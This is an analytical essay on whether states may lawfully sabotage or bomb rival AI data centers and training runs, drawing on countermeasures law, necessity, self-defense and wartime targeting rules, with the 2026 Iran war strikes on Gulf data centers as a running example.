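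These exclusions give a company a reason to hope that investigators don't blame a foreign government, because an official accusation could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in insurance payouts. The company may still cooperate, but its lawyers will want to control what it says about the attacker. This could slow attribution, which a government needs before it can retaliate or impose sanctions. A government could remove this conflict of interest by promising in advance to cover some of the losses. An existing federal program shares the cost of terrorism inside the United States, but Congress didn't design it for sabotage by a rival great power, and it doesn't cover data centers in the Gulf.

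If an uninsured Chinese state data center burns down, taxpayers bear the cost, but a government can usually find the money to rebuild. A private company might have to persuade nervous lenders first. Amazon could easily pay for its damage in the Gulf, but a start-up that rents a single cluster might not survive a long interruption, even if the landlord's insurance pays for the building.

### What military customers change

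A company's customers may matter more to an attacker than its owners. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), Muhammad Saad argues that American policy turned the Gulf's data centers into targets. To get American chips, the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to give up Huawei equipment and Chinese technology platforms. The US military also used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence and to identify targets in Iran. G42 then became one of only two non-American companies on an Iranian target list.

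G42 supports Saad's argument, since American ownership can't explain why the company is on the list. His account of Amazon is weaker because Just Security's lawyers found no public evidence that the military used the sites Iran hit.

Hickey and colleagues note that cloud companies usually keep military customers' data on the same machines as everyone else's, separated by software, so an attacker can claim that the whole building serves the military. They recommend that companies publicize the civilian uses of their data centers and the harm an attack would do to civilians. Such publicity might restrain a government that worries about its reputation, but it could also help a less scrupulous one identify where an attack would cause the most disruption.

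Military contracts bring some protection in return. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reports that the head of a defense technology company advised civilian firms to coordinate with the military for protection. Doing so may bring a company better warnings and perhaps air defenses, but an enemy could treat the cooperation as proof that the site is military. The contracts may also require the company to keep working through a crisis. Hickey and colleagues say the US government agrees to cover a contractor's losses only in narrow circumstances, such as when an agency has called the risk "unusually hazardous". A frontier laboratory with military contracts could therefore be more exposed without being much better protected.

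### Whether attackers get away with it

There is little evidence that governments treat damage to a company as an ordinary crime, as an attacker may hope. Saudi Arabia responded quietly to the attack on state-owned Aramco, while the United States imposed sanctions sooner after the attack on Sony, a private studio, than after the SolarWinds hack, which had reached its own agencies. Who owned the computers probably mattered less than the fact that the Sony attack destroyed data while the SolarWinds hack was spying. That would fit Leal and Musgrave's experiment, in which the type of target made less difference than the damage.

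Private ownership may make it harder for a government to ignore an attack. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, although the attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security. Once the public knows that a foreign state has wrecked an American company's cluster, the president will face demands to respond. A Chinese state operator could probably keep quiet for longer, which would let Beijing respond secretly or not at all.

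The president may still respond mildly, but American policy has this weakness when all kinds of targets are attacked, and nationalizing the laboratories wouldn't fix it.

### How AI-assisted hacking changes defenses

AI is making both attack and defense faster. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes hackers, some of them suspected of working for states, who used Claude both for advice and to run parts of their operations. The company disrupted cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic caught these cases on its own service, so they provide little evidence about attackers who run models on their own computers.

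American laboratories can use new models to find flaws in their own systems before rivals get anything comparable. Before releasing a version of Mythos 5 to the public, Anthropic let selected organizations use its models to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's advantage may not last long. The blogger who analyzed the company's risk report thinks that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, is equally good at hacking, though he gives no test results. Even a lead of a few months would help only companies that repaired their systems promptly.

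Some of these repairs help both countries. Chinese and American data centers run much of the same open-source software, including Linux. In 2025, a researcher used an OpenAI model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux. When an American company publishes a fix for such a flaw, Chinese operators can install it too. Whoever is slower to install it becomes easier to attack, because hackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was.

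New construction may cancel some of the security gains. Anthropic expects its systems to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. China could have the same problem if it builds its national network quickly. Both countries will probably also give AI agents more control over their clusters, and an agent allowed to delete jobs can do as much damage as an employee with the same permission.

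## What the law of countermeasures allows outside war

Outside war, a state that suffers sabotage may sometimes take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoing state stop or repair its wrong. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, and Article 22 excuses a countermeasure that meets them. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

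The basic conditions have wide support. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a report by European and Chinese experts for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, discusses much the same conditions. But Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that state practice and court decisions have left the details unclear, and that old debates have resurfaced over cyber operations.

The best-known attempt to apply the rules to hacking is a manual by a group of experts brought together by a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018), an article summarizing the manual's second edition, traces the project to a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007. According to Schmitt, the first edition covered war, and the second, from 2017, added peacetime. Government lawyers consult the manual, but it is not legally binding.

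Suppose hackers from state B corrupt a training run at a private laboratory in state A. The run used 40,000 chips, and the laboratory loses five weeks of work, or 200,000 chip-weeks, but no equipment breaks. A considers disabling a 100,000-chip cluster in B owned by a private AI company that had no part in the sabotage. If the cluster were offline for two weeks, the company would also lose 200,000 chip-weeks.

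### Whether B has broken a rule

A can take countermeasures only if B has broken an international obligation it owed to A. It isn't enough that B's hackers have committed a crime under A's law. No treaty specifically forbids sabotaging AI projects, so A has to rely on more general rules.

One such rule forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other may decide for itself. A can reasonably argue that B broke this rule if B corrupted the run to force A's government to give up an AI program. The argument is weaker if B only wanted its own companies to get ahead, because B was then not trying to change any government decision.

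A could also argue that B violated A's sovereignty, meaning A's authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can be unlawful for this reason alone. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, and the US Defense Department's top lawyer took a similar view in 2020. France, Germany and China treat sovereignty as a binding rule in cyberspace. The African Union said in 2024 that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computer systems in another state without permission.

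The manual's experts agreed that sovereignty is a rule but disagreed about how much harm it takes to break it. They thought physical damage was enough, as was disabling equipment so that it needs repair. They couldn't agree on whether an operation that only alters data, as B's did, breaks the rule.

If altering data abroad doesn't violate international law, A can't take countermeasures, but it could lawfully corrupt a training run in B without them. However, A plans to disable a cluster, which interferes with equipment more than altering data does, so its response could be unlawful even if B's sabotage was not.

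### Whether B is responsible

A must also attribute the sabotage to B. According to the Commission's commentary in *State responsibility*, a state is responsible for its soldiers and officials even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for private hackers only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. In a case about American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that heavy subsidies did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the law. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which those violations occurred.

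If engineers at a state telecom company in B attacked the laboratory on their own initiative, B would not normally be responsible, because state ownership alone doesn't make a company's actions the state's. B probably wouldn't be responsible either for an attack by an AI agent that a private company released and the government didn't control, although B might be at fault if it knew about the agent and failed to stop it.

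Proving that a state is responsible for sabotage can take decades. The commentary cites two cases from the First World War, when German agents destroyed a munitions depot and a shell factory in New Jersey while the United States was still neutral. A claims commission rejected the American case for lack of proof in 1930 and accepted it only in 1939.

If State A acts sooner, it does so at its own risk, according to *Countermeasures*, the Commission's commentary on Articles 49 to 54. An honest mistake would not excuse it. A government that is 93 percent sure of the culprit still has a 7 percent chance of wronging a state that was not responsible, and it would then owe that state reparation.

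### The demand and the aim

Before taking countermeasures, A must call on B to stop and to repair the damage, tell B that it has decided to act, and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets a state skip the notice and the offer when it urgently needs to preserve its rights, for example by freezing assets before the other side can withdraw them. A could argue that this exception applies because advance notice would let B protect the cluster. A must still make the original demand, perhaps privately through a channel for AI incidents. Britain is more permissive and said in 2018 that a state need not always give notice, partly because notice could expose sensitive capabilities.

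A may take countermeasures only to make B stop the sabotage, if it is continuing, and make reparation, not to punish B. A may ask B to promise not to repeat the sabotage, but if B has stopped and paid compensation, its refusal to promise would rarely justify countermeasures. A also can't act just to restore the balance in the AI race. It can claim compensation for the five weeks it lost, but it can't obtain that compensation by delaying B by five weeks. Once B has met its obligations, A must end the countermeasures, even if B is still ahead.

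A covert response that B takes for an accident is therefore hard to justify, because it gives B no reason to pay compensation.

The sabotage may be over before anyone notices it. Even then, A can take countermeasures to obtain reparation, unless the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions and B is cooperating with it. This exception is unlikely to matter between the United States and China, because neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

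### Proportionality and the Air Services award

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. In the leading example, from 1978, Pan Am planned six flights a week from the American west coast to Paris, with passengers changing to a smaller aircraft in London. France said its air treaty with the United States didn't allow the change of aircraft. On May 3 French police surrounded the plane at Orly airport, and the captain had to return to London without letting his passengers off.

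The next day the United States proposed arbitration. On May 31 it ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris, starting July 12, for as long as France kept Pan Am out. The Arbitral Tribunal's full award, *Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946 case (United States/France)* (1978), records that the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on July 11, and the United States never carried out the ban.

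In the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978, annotated extract), the arbitral tribunal decided that Pan Am could change aircraft in London and that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did. The tribunal considered both the airlines' losses and the principle at stake, since the United States had similar treaties with many other countries, and found that the American measures did not seem clearly disproportionate. One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about that finding.

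The award gives A some support, because A would be answering damage to one AI project by damaging another, much as the United States answered a restriction on flights with one of its own. *Countermeasures* notes that a measure is more likely to be necessary and proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the wrong, or a closely related one. Retaliation in kind therefore has a modest legal advantage, although no rule requires countermeasures to be in kind.

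Each side would lose 200,000 chip-weeks, which also looks commensurate. A would have more trouble justifying the larger strike that a weaker state needs to restore its relative position. A could cite the tribunal's description of countermeasures as a way "to restore equality between the Parties". But the tribunal was discussing how to bring two governments back to negotiations over a treaty, and had no reason to consider which was ahead in a technology race.

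A count of chips may also leave out the most important effects of a countermeasure. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, but that Czechoslovakia's response of diverting the river was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of a common resource. If the cluster in B also ran hospital systems, A would likewise have to consider the harm to patients.

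The Air Services award is a weak precedent for sabotage. The ruling on the American response was advisory, and the ban never took effect, although the Commission's commentary describes the flights as suspended. The United States had also acted openly and could easily have withdrawn its order. Even so, the Arbitral Tribunal called countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party" and warned of escalation.

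### Reversibility and force

A countermeasure suspends an obligation only temporarily, so if A has a choice, it should pick one it can undo. It doesn't have to be able to undo every effect. A can let the cluster start working again, even though the company won't get back the two weeks it lost. According to *Countermeasures*, irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

Countermeasures also must not involve force. In 2007 a tribunal rejected Suriname's claim that a military threat was a lawful countermeasure against Guyana. The manual's experts decided when a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional operations. They considered Stuxnet a use of force because it broke centrifuges. Malware that permanently ruined thousands of AI chips would probably be a use of force too. A minority of the experts would have allowed limited force in response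 to a small unlawful use of force, but this wouldn't justify force by A, because B damaged only data.

| What A does to the cluster | Whether A can undo it | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off access for two weeks and then restores it | Yes, except for the lost time | Could be lawful if A meets the other conditions |
| Deletes data that the company has copied elsewhere | Mostly | Harder to defend than an outage |
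| Deletes the only copy of a model's weights | No | Probably unlawful as irreparable damage |
| Permanently ruins the chips with malware | No | Probably unlawful as a use of force |
| Fires a missile at the building | No | Unlawful unless A can claim self-defense |

Some obligations remain in force whatever B has done. A must still respect fundamental human rights, which is another reason to avoid a cluster that hospitals use. It also can't break into the files of B's embassy, because diplomatic documents stay protected during a dispute.

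### Whether a company may bear the loss

A's plan isn't unlawful merely because the company in B did nothing wrong. A would be suspending an obligation it owes to state B, whoever owns the cluster. *Countermeasures* accepts that companies may lose business or even go bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement. A's plan is harder to defend, because the harm to the company would be the means of pressure rather than a side effect. A would need to show that it chose the cluster to put pressure on B's government.

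A company may also have international rights of its own. Tribunals disagreed about this in cases that arose from a trade dispute between Mexico and the United States. Mexico thought American limits on Mexican sugar broke the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In 2002 it put a 20 percent tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar. The tax hurt American companies that produced or sold corn syrup in Mexico, and they brought claims under NAFTA's protections for foreign investors.

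In a 2007 award to Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, a NAFTA tribunal held that the treaty's investment protections were obligations between states, so Mexico could in principle defend its tax as a countermeasure. The defense failed because Mexico had not imposed the tax to make the United States comply, and because it could have pursued that aim without harming protected investments.

A year later, the tribunal in Corn Products International's case held that investors had rights of their own. A countermeasure against the United States could harm a company's interests, but it could not take away those rights. The tribunal also lacked the power to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, since the United States was not a party to the case. In 2009 a third tribunal, hearing a claim by the American company Cargill, also refused to let Mexico use countermeasures as a defense against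 an investor. Mexico lost all three cases, even though the tribunals disagreed about investors' rights.

These awards probably wouldn't help a company that owns a cluster in B, because that cluster is not a foreign investment in A. They could matter if A instead seized a data center that the company owned in A and that an investment treaty protected. Under the Corn Products tribunal's reasoning, A might have to compensate the company even if the seizure was a lawful countermeasure against B.

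The plan would also fail if the company's cluster were in a third state, such as one in the Gulf. A would violate that state's sovereignty, and B's sabotage would not excuse the violation. *State responsibility* cites a 1930 award against Germany, which had sunk a Portuguese ship in retaliation for British conduct. By the same reasoning, Iran could not have justified an attack on Saudi Aramco as a countermeasure against American or Israeli sabotage. Foreign customers who only lost service would have a weaker complaint, unless A had broken an obligation to their governments.

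### Whether allies may join in

A might want help from allies with better hackers or more economic influence. Under the manual's rule, only the injured state may take countermeasures. Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said in May 2019 that states not directly injured may also take them to support the victim (quoted in Schmitt and Watts 2021, *Collective Cyber Countermeasures*). New Zealand has said it is open to the idea in limited circumstances. France rejected it in 2019, and Canada said in 2022 that there was not yet enough state practice to support it.

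The International Law Commission left open in Article 54 whether states other than the injured one may take countermeasures, because state practice was sparse. *Countermeasures* lists some examples. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, European countries, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with it at Britain's request. In 1986 the United States suspended South African Airways' landing rights over apartheid, contrary to an aviation agreement. These measures responded to an invasion and to systematic racial oppression, which concern every state. Sabotage of one company's training run would be a weaker reason for other governments to break their own obligations to the state responsible.

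Allies may be more willing to help if the attack affects the public. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, an exercise from the center behind the manual, describes a fictional state that asks its allies for help after ransomware disrupts hospitals and trains. Allies that doubt the legality of collective countermeasures can still impose sanctions that don't breach any legal obligation.

### How the Sony attack fits these rules

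North Korea could not have justified the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as a countermeasure. A private studio made *The Interview*, so the United States was not responsible for it, and in any case a comedy about a foreign leader does not violate international law.

If the FBI was right that North Korea was responsible for the attack, the attack probably violated American sovereignty. The hackers erased thousands of computers and left the studio unable to work normally, which is more serious than altering the data in one training run. Governments that do not recognize sovereignty as a separate rule would have to show that the attack broke a different rule. The threats against cinemas were coercive, and North Korea had also demanded that the US government ban the film. But the hackers mainly pressured companies, so it is debatable whether they unlawfully coerced the United States.

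The attack very probably wasn't an armed attack, because it hurt nobody and mostly damaged data. President Obama called it "cyber vandalism", a term that fits this conclusion but isn't a legal category.

The sanctions of January 2015 probably needed no special justification, because the United States had no general obligation to do business with North Korean agencies. A cyberattack on North Korea would have been harder to justify. If the United States had caused the nine-hour internet outage in December 2014, the short duration would have helped it argue that the measure was proportionate and reversible. But it would have been hard to show that the aim was to make North Korea comply, because Obama had promised a response without publicly demanding reparation, and the US government never claimed responsibility for the outage. North Korea's connection also relied on a Chinese provider, so an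 operation against that company's equipment in China could have violated Chinese sovereignty.

### Retorsion, necessity and self-defense

A state does not have to meet the conditions for countermeasures if it uses retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. A could expel B's diplomats or end voluntary aid without proving that B had broken any rule. It could also refuse to sell chips to B's AI companies, unless it had promised otherwise in a treaty. Members of the World Trade Organization have made many such promises and normally need the organization's permission to suspend them in retaliation, although governments often invoke an exception for national security.

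Preventive sabotage of the kind MAIM describes can't be a countermeasure, because the rival has not yet committed a wrong. Training a powerful model breaks no general rule of international law. *Countermeasures* treats a prior wrong as a fundamental requirement, and the manual's experts ruled out countermeasures taken in anticipation of one. Hendrycks and Khoja's self-defense argument doesn't provide a legal basis either.

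A better legal argument might be necessity, which doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. *State responsibility* discusses an 1837 British raid that destroyed an American-owned ship supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

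A government that feared a rival's superintelligence could say that the danger was grave, but it would struggle to show that the danger was imminent and that talks or inspections could not reduce it. Crippling the rival's AI program might also harm one of the rival's essential interests. And a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, which would be a problem for any government racing to build superintelligence itself.

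Necessity is more useful while an attack is under way. If malware were spreading from a cluster in B to A's laboratories, A might be able to disable the cluster before finding out who was responsible. A would have to stop once the danger had passed, so it couldn't invoke necessity to retaliate later.

Self-defense can justify force, but only against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense. Corrupting a training run without injuring anyone or breaking anything almost certainly doesn't qualify under either view. Destroying a cluster worth billions might, particularly under France's 2019 position that a cyberattack causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack. The case for self-defense would be much stronger if sabotage killed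 employees.

Even then, A may use only the force it needs to end the attack or prevent another. If the attack is clearly over and no other is imminent, bombing B's data center in return would be an armed reprisal, which is unlawful in peacetime. If A has a right to self-defense, whether it may strike a private company's data center also depends on the laws of war.

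## When a data center may lawfully be attacked in war

Once states are fighting each other, the laws of war determine which buildings they may attack. A state at war may permanently destroy an enemy's military target, which no lawful countermeasure could do, and it doesn't first have to show that the enemy broke a rule. But it may not normally attack a civilian data center, even after the enemy has attacked one.

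### Why the right to go to war is a separate question

The laws of war apply as soon as states begin hostilities, whatever their leaders call the fighting. In Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write that Iran started armed conflicts with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain by bombarding them. A state that fired a missile at a rival's data center in peacetime would start an armed conflict, and the laws of war would cover that first missile. Malware that only spoiled a training run probably wouldn't start an armed conflict, so the peacetime rules would still apply.

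The UN Charter determines whether a state may go to war, but the rules on targets are the same either way. If the rules were looser for the victim of aggression, each side would claim to be the victim. Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman think the United States and Israel attacked Iran illegally in 2026, but their *Expert Q&A* for Just Security, a guide to targeting in that war, applies the same rules to all three countries. A state defending itself lawfully can therefore still commit war crimes, and a target can be lawful even in an illegal war.

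Many of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but its main rules on targets bind them as customary law.

### Four data centers and the two-part test

A state may attack only military objectives. A data center is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. It can contribute through its nature, location, use or purpose (its intended future use). A data center that does not meet both conditions is a civilian object, because the law has no category in between.

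| Data center | Contribution to military action | Advantage from destroying it | Military objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs military AI | Yes | Disrupts the enemy's operations | Yes |
| Stores military data that has copies elsewhere | Yes, if the data helps forces fight | Small | Probably |
| Belongs to a company with a defense contract, but has no military users | No | None | No |
| Trained a military model in the past | Not any more | None | No |

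According to Klonowska and Schmitt, having copies of its data elsewhere doesn't make a data center civilian, but it reduces the military advantage of destroying it and therefore the civilian harm an attacker may cause. UNIDIR says the attacker must assess the advantage independently of any backups. If that rule also applied when weighing civilian harm against military advantage, an attacker could bomb four data centers holding the same file and claim the file's full value each time, although the enemy would lose the file only when the last copy was destroyed. Klonowska and Schmitt's approach avoids this problem.

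To be a lawful target, a data center must itself serve the military, and its owner's defense contract isn't enough. If it were, almost any large American data center could be a target, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract that RUSI puts at $9 billion. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that a center supporting this contract is targetable, but he was describing centers that mainly serve the military, so he may agree that the contract alone isn't enough.

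A contract can still be evidence of future use. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), think a data center might qualify if its owner has explicitly agreed to host military AI there. Klonowska and Schmitt require future military use to be almost certain. The US Defense Department's law of war manual is looser and mentions "possible" future use, as Mark Lattimer points out in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

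A data center's past contribution to military operations doesn't make it a lawful target. Anthropic built its Claude model partly on 500,000 chips at an Amazon site in Indiana, and US forces reportedly used Claude in their strikes on Iran. Kalpouzos says that this history doesn't make the site a target, but that improving a model there for current military operations could.

A commercial cluster training a frontier model is harder to classify. The military advantage of attacking it is speculative if nobody knows whether the model will work or whether the armed forces will use it. A government that feared the model might still argue that no military advantage could be greater than stopping a rival's superintelligence. That argument would be stronger if the company had already agreed to hand the finished model to the military.

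The United States also claims a right to attack industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil refining. Many states reject this theory, and Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman note that even under it, a target needs a discernible connection to military action. If the theory extended to any company that helps finance a war, an enemy could use it to justify attacking American AI companies.

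### When the attacker is unsure

Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a data center is a military objective must treat it as civilian. The US manual has included this presumption since 2023. The attacker doesn't need to be absolutely certain that the target is military, and the law sets no required percentage. Klonowska and Schmitt say the certainty required depends partly on the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

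An attacker must check what a data center does for the enemy before striking it. Iranian state television said the attacks on Amazon's data centers were meant to find that out. If that were accurate, it would be an admission that the attacks were unlawful.

It is difficult to check whether a data center is doing military work because cloud companies move work between sites and hide this from outsiders. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) rejects treating a whole commercial data center as military because some military work might pass through it. However, an attacker can claim to have secret intelligence about a site, and the public can't easily test that claim.

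### How to count the civilian harm

An attacker may not strike even a military objective if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This proportionality rule doesn't entitle a state to do as much damage as it suffered, so a state that lost 10,000 chips may not destroy 10,000 enemy chips on that basis alone.

How to count civilian harm is disputed for dual-use facilities, which serve both civilian and military users. Suppose a data center has 500 military servers and 9,500 civilian ones in the same building, and an attacker expects a missile to destroy them all.

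| Expected result | US and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 500 military servers | Not civilian harm | Not civilian harm |
| Loss of 9,500 civilian servers | Not counted, because they are part of the target | Counted |
| Deaths of two civilian technicians | Counted | Counted |
| Damage to a house next door | Counted | Counted |
| Deaths of three patients soon after a hospital's system fails | Counted | Counted |
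| A day without mobile payments | Not counted | Not counted |

The two views differ only over the civilian servers. That difference could decide whether a strike on an empty building at night is lawful, but it matters less if people are likely to die. Israel applied its view after bombing Gaza's Jalaa building in 2021. It said Hamas's use of part of the building made all of it a military objective, and it did not count damage to the civilian offices inside as civilian harm.

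There is also a dispute over whether attackers must count deaths that occur later. The US manual excludes "remote harms", partly because they are hard to predict, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wants attackers to consider indirect effects too. If patients died weeks after a strike because it had destroyed their records, American commanders might not have to count those deaths.

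An attacker must also take feasible precautions, which may include a warning, a different weapon or a different target. A data center can't move, so a warning to the staff will often be possible. If malware could cut off the military users as effectively as a missile, the attacker might have to use it instead. Moffet and Travers think that a physical attack on a shared data center may be indiscriminate even if the military uses it. That is hard to reconcile with the dominant view that the whole building becomes a military objective.

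Staff remain civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy might claim that employees do so when they refine AI models that identify military targets. That claim would be much weaker for a technician who repairs the cooling system.

### Whether data is an object

Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an object. If only physical things are objects, as Israel said in 2020, losing civilian data doesn't count as damage unless it leads to physical harm. On this view, the loss of the customer data that Amazon permanently lost in Bahrain would not count as civilian harm. France said in 2019 that civilian data such as bank and medical records is protected.

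Whether data counts as an object matters even more for malware. Suppose a state at war deletes the only copy of a commercial laboratory's model weights without damaging any chips. The ban on attacking civilian objects may not apply if data isn't an object, but if it is, the deletion is unlawful unless the weights are a military objective. UNIDIR also asks whether military data could itself be a lawful target. If so, an attacker might have a reason to destroy the hardware that stores it.

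### "They hit our data center first"

Suppose state B destroys a civilian data center in state A, and A considers bombing a commercial AI cluster in B. The two-part test concerns what B's cluster does, which B's attack hasn't changed. If the cluster helps run B's air defenses, A could have attacked it anyway. If it serves only civilians, it remains a civilian object. Iran was therefore wrong to claim that it was free to attack American and Israeli banks because of the strike on Bank Sepah.

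Publishing a list of companies, as Iran did, does not make them lawful targets, because each target has to qualify separately. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman make the same point about President Trump's threat to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran, in Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations*. They also doubt that destroying infrastructure to force concessions in negotiations offers a definite military advantage. A strike meant only to catch up in an AI race would have a similar problem.

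Lattimer cites International Criminal Court rulings that an attack can be a crime against civilians even if it also serves a military purpose.

### Belligerent reprisals

The exception is a belligerent reprisal, a breach of the laws of war that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaching them. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman list strict conditions in their Just Security guide. The enemy's violation must be continuing, and other ways of stopping it must have failed. The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation and may not be taken for revenge. Senior leaders must approve it and announce it as a reprisal, and it must end once the enemy complies.

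Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians and civilian objects, which would include a commercial data center. It also forbids reprisals against cultural property, the natural environment, dams, nuclear power stations and things that civilians need to survive. China is a party, but the treaty itself wouldn't govern a war between China and the United States.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions bind all these countries, but their bans on reprisals protect groups such as prisoners of war, the wounded and people in occupied territory, not an ordinary data center in the enemy's own country. A state outside the protocol is therefore barred from attacking one in reprisal only if customary law also forbids it.

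The United States says the bans on reprisals in Additional Protocol I have not become customary law. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 1987 that "reciprocity has been the major sanction underlying the laws of war" and that giving up reprisals would remove a deterrent that protects civilians. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman think it is reasonable to argue that at least some of the bans have become customary law, but accept that this is contested. A separate Just Security article says customary law now forbids reprisals that target civilians. Property such as a data center may be less firmly protected than people.

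Even on the American view, few acts of retaliation in kind would qualify. A could bomb a civilian cluster in B if B kept attacking A's civilian data centers despite protests and A openly promised to stop when B did. A secret strike wouldn't qualify, nor would one meant to recover A's lead. If B had attacked only once, A would struggle to show a continuing violation, although the US manual also accepts the aim of preventing future violations.

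The dispute over Iran's power plants shows how much the lawfulness of a reprisal depends on the attacker's purpose. In Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026), the retired Air Force lawyer Charles Dunlap argued that bombing the plants could be a lawful reprisal for Iran's attacks on neutral ships. He cited Trump's explicit warning and the failure of diplomacy. Responding to similar claims, Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman argued that Trump wanted to force Iran to accept a deal, which is not the purpose of a reprisal. Their objection is strong, because Trump had described that aim himself.

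A reprisal may also fail to stop the enemy's violations. Just Security's *Reprisals and the Paradox of Trust* (2026) explains that for a reprisal to work, the enemy must accept that it acted first, that the reprisal responds to that act, and that the attacks will end if it changes its behavior. Enemies fighting such a war probably don't trust each other that much. The article adds that no party to the Iran war had claimed to be carrying out reprisals in the legal sense.

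### How lawyers judged the strikes of 2026

Lawyers agree that the public evidence doesn't show that the March strikes on Amazon were lawful, but they disagree about whether it is enough to call them unlawful. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use at the time and weren't almost certain to have one later. They won't give a final judgment without knowing how the sites were used. They say military forces might have run AI there because nearby computers respond faster.

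Klonowska and Schmitt's caution is better supported, since a war crime also depends on what the attackers knew and intended. But if RUSI is right that Iran probably didn't know whether enemy forces used the sites, the strikes were probably unlawful even if some military work was running there.

Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to judge the strikes reported in Tehran on March 5, though they think such strikes risk being indiscriminate. Bank Sepah, whose data center was hit later, allegedly financed the Iranian military. That might matter under the American theory about industries that sustain a war, but most critics of that theory would want evidence that the data center directly helped Iranian forces fight. Sharif University's data center, also hit later, reportedly supported a national AI platform, but that would not make it a military objective.

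A firmer judgment would require knowing who ran what on the servers, what the attackers had learned beforehand and what civilian harm they expected. For the strikes in Tehran, it would also help to know which country carried out each one. Governments may never release this information. Israel said, in response to UN criticism of its strikes in Gaza, that no state has to disclose its intelligence about an attack. Lattimer notes that courts can sometimes infer an attacker's purpose from the circumstances without such disclosure, as a UN tribunal did when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo.
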